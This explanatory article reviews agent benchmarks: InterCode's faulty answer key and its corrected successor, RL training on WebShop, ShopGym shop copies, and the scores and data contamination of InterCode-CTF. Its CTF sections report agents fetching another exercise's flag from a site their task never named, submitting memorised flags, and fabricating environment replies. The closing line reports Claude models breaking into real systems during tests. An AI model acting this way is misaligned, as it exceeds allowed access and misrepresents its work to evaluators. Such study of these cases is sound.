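InterCode's grades depend on the accuracy of its gold answers. Westenfelder and colleagues, most of them at MIT, checked the Bash data by hand. They counted 224 pairs of requests and commands, rather than the 200 in the original paper. They found at least one fault in 102 of the 224 pairs and another 11 that were duplicates, which left 111 sound pairs, just under half.

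In 57 pairs, the request described something impossible or left out necessary information. In 67, the gold command didn't do what the request asked or didn't run. In 32, the container lacked something that a valid command needed, such as a file or a utility. These numbers add up to more than 102 because 43 pairs had more than one kind of fault.

Yang and colleagues' example of the Bash version has two of these problems. The request is to combine all the text files in a folder into a single file. It doesn't name the new file, but the gold command writes to concated.txt, so an agent would have to guess the name. The gold command also lacks the backslash needed before its semicolon. Bash therefore ends the command too early, the search fails, and the new file stays empty, so an agent that combined the files properly would lose points.

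Yang and colleagues tested their data by submitting each gold command as if an agent had written it and checking that it ran and earned a reward of 1. This test can catch a broken scoring program, but it can't catch a gold command that runs but does the wrong thing, because the command is compared with itself.

An ambiguous request can also waste an agent's turns. One task was to "Count md5sum" of all the Python files in a folder. The program md5sum computes a checksum, a short code that identifies a file's contents, and the gold command computes one checksum from the checksums of all the files. GPT-3.5 took "count" in the ordinary sense and twice answered 4. Its fourth command did the same calculation as the gold command, except that it removed the dash md5sum prints after the result, but the episode still ran to the tenth turn and failed.

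Westenfelder and colleagues also found a bug in the script that resets the containers. InterCode runs the agent's command and the gold command in separate containers, and the bug let differences build up between their file systems, so even a correct command could give a different result from the gold command. They didn't estimate how many scores this changed.

The faults make the 2023 Bash results hard to interpret. GPT-4's best success rate, 48.5%, is close to the share of sound pairs, but this may be a coincidence. An agent can sometimes match a faulty gold command, especially with ten graded guesses, and can also fail on a sound pair.

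The researchers repaired 82 of the faulty pairs and removed the duplicates and 20 pairs they couldn't fix. This left 193 pairs, and they wrote 117 more using Linux books and tutorials. That makes 310, though they give the final number of requests as 300. Westenfelder's *Dataset Card for InterCode-Corrections* provides a file with notes on each error. The new benchmark, InterCode-ALFA, has two accepted commands for every request.

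It also has a new way to compare outputs. Different commands can correctly report a folder's disk usage, but one prints a plain number and another prints the size in a more readable form. InterCode's word comparison treats these outputs as different. Westenfelder and colleagues tested it on their 300 pairs of equivalent commands, and it failed to recognize 35% of them as equivalent. When GPT-4 judged the outputs instead, it missed 9%.

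But some of those 300 pairs are only loosely equivalent. In *NL2SH ALFA*, the published dataset, one request is for the number of files in the current folder. One accepted command counts the lines of a short folder listing, and the other counts the lines of a long one. The long listing has an extra line at the top, so the commands give different numbers. Both numbers are too high because they include the entries for the folder itself and its parent. InterCode's comparison correctly treated the two answers as different.

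With a single attempt and no examples, GPT-4 solved 68% of the tasks in the new benchmark, compared with 34.0% in the original one-turn test, and the newer GPT-4o solved 74%. The two GPT-4 scores aren't directly comparable, because the scoring changed and some of the added tasks are very easy, such as printing "hello world". For this experiment, the researchers used a smaller language model instead of GPT-4 to compare outputs, which made scoring cheaper but less accurate.

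## How others have used them for training and safety tests

The 2022 ReAct experiments used WebShop only to test a large model. By 2025 and 2026, researchers were using it mainly to train models by reinforcement learning. InterCode became better known for a set of security exercises, which Google DeepMind and others have used to measure how well models can hack.

### Comparing attempts at the same request

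Much of the recent training builds on a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same request several times. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, give the formula for the credit A that each attempt i receives:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / sd(R)

R_i is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0, the mean is 0.25, and each success gets a credit of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. Each attempt is compared only with other attempts at the same request, so a hard request doesn't count against the model.

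In *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) updated their model 150 times, each time after eight attempts at each of 16 shopping requests. That makes 19,200 episodes, all scored by WebShop itself.

### Credit for single steps

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit. If an agent searches well, finds the right shoes and then forgets the size, the good search loses as much credit as the mistake.

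A 2025 method called GiGPO adds a second comparison. It finds points where different attempts reached the same page and compares how well each attempt went from there. But it judges each choice by a single continuation, so a later mistake can still make a good choice look bad. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the request is for the color Zest and the size 5X, and the agent has already picked the color. In one attempt it then picked 5X but failed later. In another it clicked Zest again, which was pointless, but went on to succeed, so GiGPO gave that click more credit than the choice of 5X.

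Their own method, ConCal, also uses other attempts in which the agent took the same step from the same page and arrived at the same next page. It estimates the value of being on that page as

V = (Y + n × M) / (n + 1)

Y is the estimate from the attempt itself, M is the average over all matching visits, and n is the number of attempts those visits came from. With three attempts, the average gets three-quarters of the weight. The method then works backward, using the better estimates to improve those for earlier actions. In the Zest example, it correctly ranked picking the size higher. Across WebShop, its ranking of two actions agreed with the results of separate attempts 81.8% of the time, compared with 74.5% for single continuations.

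Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, look for the important actions and then test them. A language model compares a successful attempt with failed ones and picks up to four consecutive actions that may have made the difference. A program restores the store to its state just before those actions and just after them, and the agent continues eight times from each point. If it succeeds twice from the first point and six times from the second, the chosen actions get an extra credit of 0.5. The method needs an environment that a program can reset exactly, which no live store allows. The choice of actions also matters, since picking them at random gave a success rate of 42.4%, lower than the 45.7% from GRPO alone.

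In 2022, Yao and colleagues noticed that their agent stopped exploring after reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues worked on this problem with an agent that writes itself tips after each attempt and reads some of them in later ones. The agent also earns a small extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, and this reward shrinks as it reaches more states like them. Liu and colleagues report an 11.3% improvement over GRPO on WebShop.

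### Scores from different versions of the store

WebShop results from 2026 can differ by 30 points because researchers set up the store differently.

| | Chen and colleagues | Jung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Products in the store | 1,000 | not stated |
| Requests | generated by a program | the 500 original test requests |
| Step limit | 15 | 15 |
| Task score | 90.2 | not reported |
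| Success rate | 79.7% | 47.9% |

Jung and colleagues used the newer and larger model but got a much lower success rate. The requests and the size of the store are likely causes. A program can copy an option's name straight from the product listing, while the workers who wrote the original requests used their own words. The right product is also easier to find in a store of 1,000 products. The training method doesn't explain the gap, which is nearly the same with plain GRPO (71.4% in Chen and colleagues' comparison and 45.7% in Jung and colleagues').

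Only Jung and colleagues' result can reasonably be compared with the human results from 2022, when experts succeeded in 59.6% of tasks and all the tested workers together in 50%. Their trained model was close to the average worker but well below the experts. Even this comparison is rough, since the catalogs may have differed. The model was also small, so its result is weak evidence of what the largest models of 2026 could do with the same training.

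The same model and method can also give different results in different papers. *ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 56.8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO, almost 15 points below the figure Chen and colleagues took from earlier work. Wang and colleagues raised the success rate to 67.0% by adding two exercises to the training, predicting the next page from an action and guessing the action from the pages before and after it. Their best result, with Qwen2.5-7B and GiGPO, was a task score of 88.4 and a success rate of 76.3%. They followed the training configuration of the software Chen and colleagues used, so their store was probably similar, and their scores shouldn't be compared with the human ones either.

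Many of the reported gains are small compared with the variation between runs. ConCal beat GiGPO by 5.9 points, but ConCal's success rate had a standard deviation of 3.4 points over three training runs. Wang and colleagues' exercises improved GiGPO by 1.1 points on the 7B model. The ranking of methods can also change between papers. GiGPO did better than GRPO in both of those papers, but it scored almost five points lower than GRPO with Jung and colleagues' 4B model.

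A high score after training also partly reflects knowledge of this particular store. Before training on WebShop, Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeded in 5.2% of tasks. Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, also without WebShop training, succeeded in 35.9%, less than half the small model's rate after training.

### Wrong sizes and colors

The 2022 agents were weakest at choosing product options, and newer models still make mistakes there. Xiong, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLPYRAMID*, gave four large models a library of written skills, such as general instructions for searching and comparing, and tested them on 200 WebShop tasks without training them. In some failures, the agent searched, browsed and bought in the right order but picked the wrong size, color, quantity or variant. In others, the general instructions led the agent to drop a rare but essential word from its search, so it found a similar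 product that didn't match the request.

The skills helped much more in two other environments, one about household chores and one about school science. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to shopping having a simple procedure, so there is little general method to learn and success depends on the details of each request. That dependence on details also explains why it helps to give credit to single steps, since one click on a size in WebShop can decide whether the whole episode succeeds.

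### Real shops and their copies

Yao and colleagues had tried their agents on Amazon and eBay, but real shops change all the time, so nobody can repeat such a test exactly. In *ShopGym*, Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed a way to copy real shops instead. Most of the team worked at Shopify, which provides software for online stores. AI agents explore a shop and describe its pages, menus and filters. Other agents use this description to write the code for a new shop, test it in a browser and fix the faults. A fully synthetic shop cost about 60 dollars to generate.

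To check the method, they made copies of three real shops, with the real products but invented names and contact details, and ran GPT-5 on matching tasks in both. It succeeded in 72.7% of tasks in the real shops and 72.4% in the copies, and took about 13 steps in each. It also failed in similar ways, most often by not visiting a page the task required.

The averages were nearly equal, but results on some kinds of task differed more. GPT-5 found the returns policy in 44.4% of attempts in the real shops and 66.7% in the copies, where the policy pages were shorter. Filtering was also easier in the copies, but tasks with many steps were slightly harder.

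In 26.8% of the matched pairs of runs, GPT-5 succeeded in one version of the shop and failed in the other. Some of this is ordinary variation, since a model can also succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on another in the same shop. If the two results were unrelated, about 40% of the pairs would have differed. The copies are therefore useful for measuring average performance, but success in a copy doesn't guarantee success on the same task in the real shop. GPT-5 also judged whether each run had succeeded, so any consistent errors in its judging could affect the results for both versions.

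### InterCode-CTF

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, the solver has to find a hidden string, the flag, in a set of files or a deliberately vulnerable program. Yang, Prabhakar, Yao and coauthors turned 100 of these exercises into InterCode tasks in *Language Agents as Hackers* (2023). They worried that people could misuse language agents for cyberattacks, and wanted evidence of what the agents could do. The exercises come from picoCTF, a practice site for high school students, and cover subjects such as cryptography and digital forensics. Scoring is simpler than for InterCode's Bash tasks, because a submitted flag is either right or wrong.

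GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 exercises. According to *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), it solved 20 of the 33 general exercises but only 4 of the 19 in cryptography. *Language Agents as Hackers* concluded that agents had "rudimentary cybersecurity knowledge" but needed further development to complete tasks with many steps.

Google DeepMind then used the exercises in a March 2024 study of dangerous capabilities in its models. Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's public collection of tests, includes 78 of Yang and colleagues' exercises and omits 22 that need internet access.

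### Why the score rose so quickly

Scores on InterCode-CTF rose sharply during 2024.

| Test | Date | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, GPT-4 | 2023 | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 1.0 | March 2024 | 24 of 81 | 29.6% |
| EnIGMA | September 2024 | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| Turtayev and colleagues, GPT-4o and o1-preview | December 2024 | 81 of 85 | 95% |

*EnIGMA*, by Talor Abramovich and colleagues, describes an agent with new tools for using interactive programs such as debuggers. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research got a higher score with ordinary methods and without such tools. Readers can use their experiments to separate several causes of the increase.

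Part of their 23-point lead over EnIGMA comes from the 15 exercises they excluded. Twelve needed unavailable internet resources, two needed the model to look at images, and one had an out-of-date flag. When they reran the original kind of agent with GPT-4, it again solved 40 exercises, but this now counted as 47% instead of 40%. If the excluded exercises counted as failures, their best agent would have scored 81%, nine points above EnIGMA. DeepMind had also excluded exercises, but it isn't clear which, because its main text mentions 19 and its appendix lists 26.

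More attempts also helped. The best agent had up to five attempts at each exercise, starting over each time, and needed to succeed only once. With the original kind of agent, going from one attempt to ten raised the number of exercises solved from 40 to 53 for GPT-4 and from 26 to 43 for GPT-4o.

The largest gains came from changes to the agent's setup. At first it could take only ten actions, and it saw only its last five steps and up to 500 characters of each output. It often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. Turtayev and colleagues gave it up to 30 turns and its full history, installed programs it had tried to use, made it write commands in a fixed format, and used ReAct. With these changes, GPT-4o solved 78 exercises in five attempts. Before them, GPT-4o had solved 43 in ten attempts.

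Adding a plan written by o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, brought the total to 81. The researchers then changed one part of this agent at a time:

| Change to the best agent | Solved out of 85 |
|---|---|
| No change | 81 |
| Plan written by GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No plan | 78 |
| No extra programs | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No fixed format for commands | 73 |
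| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

Using a weaker model reduced performance the most, followed by removing the fixed format. Differences of two or three exercises could be due to chance. The table may also understate each part's importance, because the agent still had five attempts and all the other improvements.

A low first score can therefore mean that the test was badly set up for the model. This matters more in a safety test than in most others, because an attacker can look for better tools and try again after a failure. Anthropic had a similar experience when it entered its model Claude in the picoCTF competition of March 2025. Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher copied the exercises into a chat window by hand, and much faster once it could use a computer with standard security software. Counting the best of several attempts is a sensible way to estimate what a determined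 attacker might achieve, but it is a poor measure of how reliably the model works.

### Answers that models may have seen

The 95% could also be too high because models may have seen the exercises and their solutions during training. InterCode-CTF's exercises and flags are public, and people have posted solutions to many picoCTF exercises online. Turtayev and colleagues began to suspect this when an agent based on GPT-3.5 got stuck and submitted flags from unrelated exercises.

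The researchers tested for memorization by asking an agent to submit flags without solving the exercises. It got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, and the researchers thought those flags might be easy to guess. Even if all nine came from memory, removing those exercises would leave 72 of 76 solved, still about 95%. But the test could only detect remembered flags. A model that remembered someone else's solution would still have to carry out the steps, and would appear to have worked them out itself.

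In another case, an agent working on one exercise visited a different exercise's website, which its task had not mentioned, and found that exercise's flag. Turtayev and colleagues concluded that the models had probably seen part of the collection in training, though they believed the improvements from better working conditions were real. *EnIGMA* reports a related problem that it calls "soliloquizing", in which the model makes up the environment's replies instead of waiting for real ones.

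New competitions avoid leaked answers because nobody has published the solutions yet. In the 2025 picoCTF competition, Claude solved 32 of 41 new exercises and placed 297th out of 10,460 teams. This result supports the view that models had really reached a good high school level by then. In two much harder competitions that April, Claude solved nothing.

### What developers use now

InterCode-CTF no longer separates the best models. In February 2026, the Inspect Evals maintainers reported 93.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 89.7% for GPT-5.1 on their 78 exercises. The difference is three exercises, which is within the margin of error, and stronger models have come out since.

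Turtayev and colleagues recommended moving to harder collections, such as NYU CTF and the challenges on Hack The Box, a commercial training site. Google DeepMind built its own tests, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a "key skills" benchmark with challenges for experienced professionals, based on a study of what makes major cyberattacks expensive. The company had retired the other cybersecurity tests from its earlier model reports because they added little information. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of the benchmark, but it solved none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. The first version therefore had little room left to measure improvement by November 2025, two years after InterCode-CTF came out.

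Isolating these tests also matters more as models become more capable. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet.
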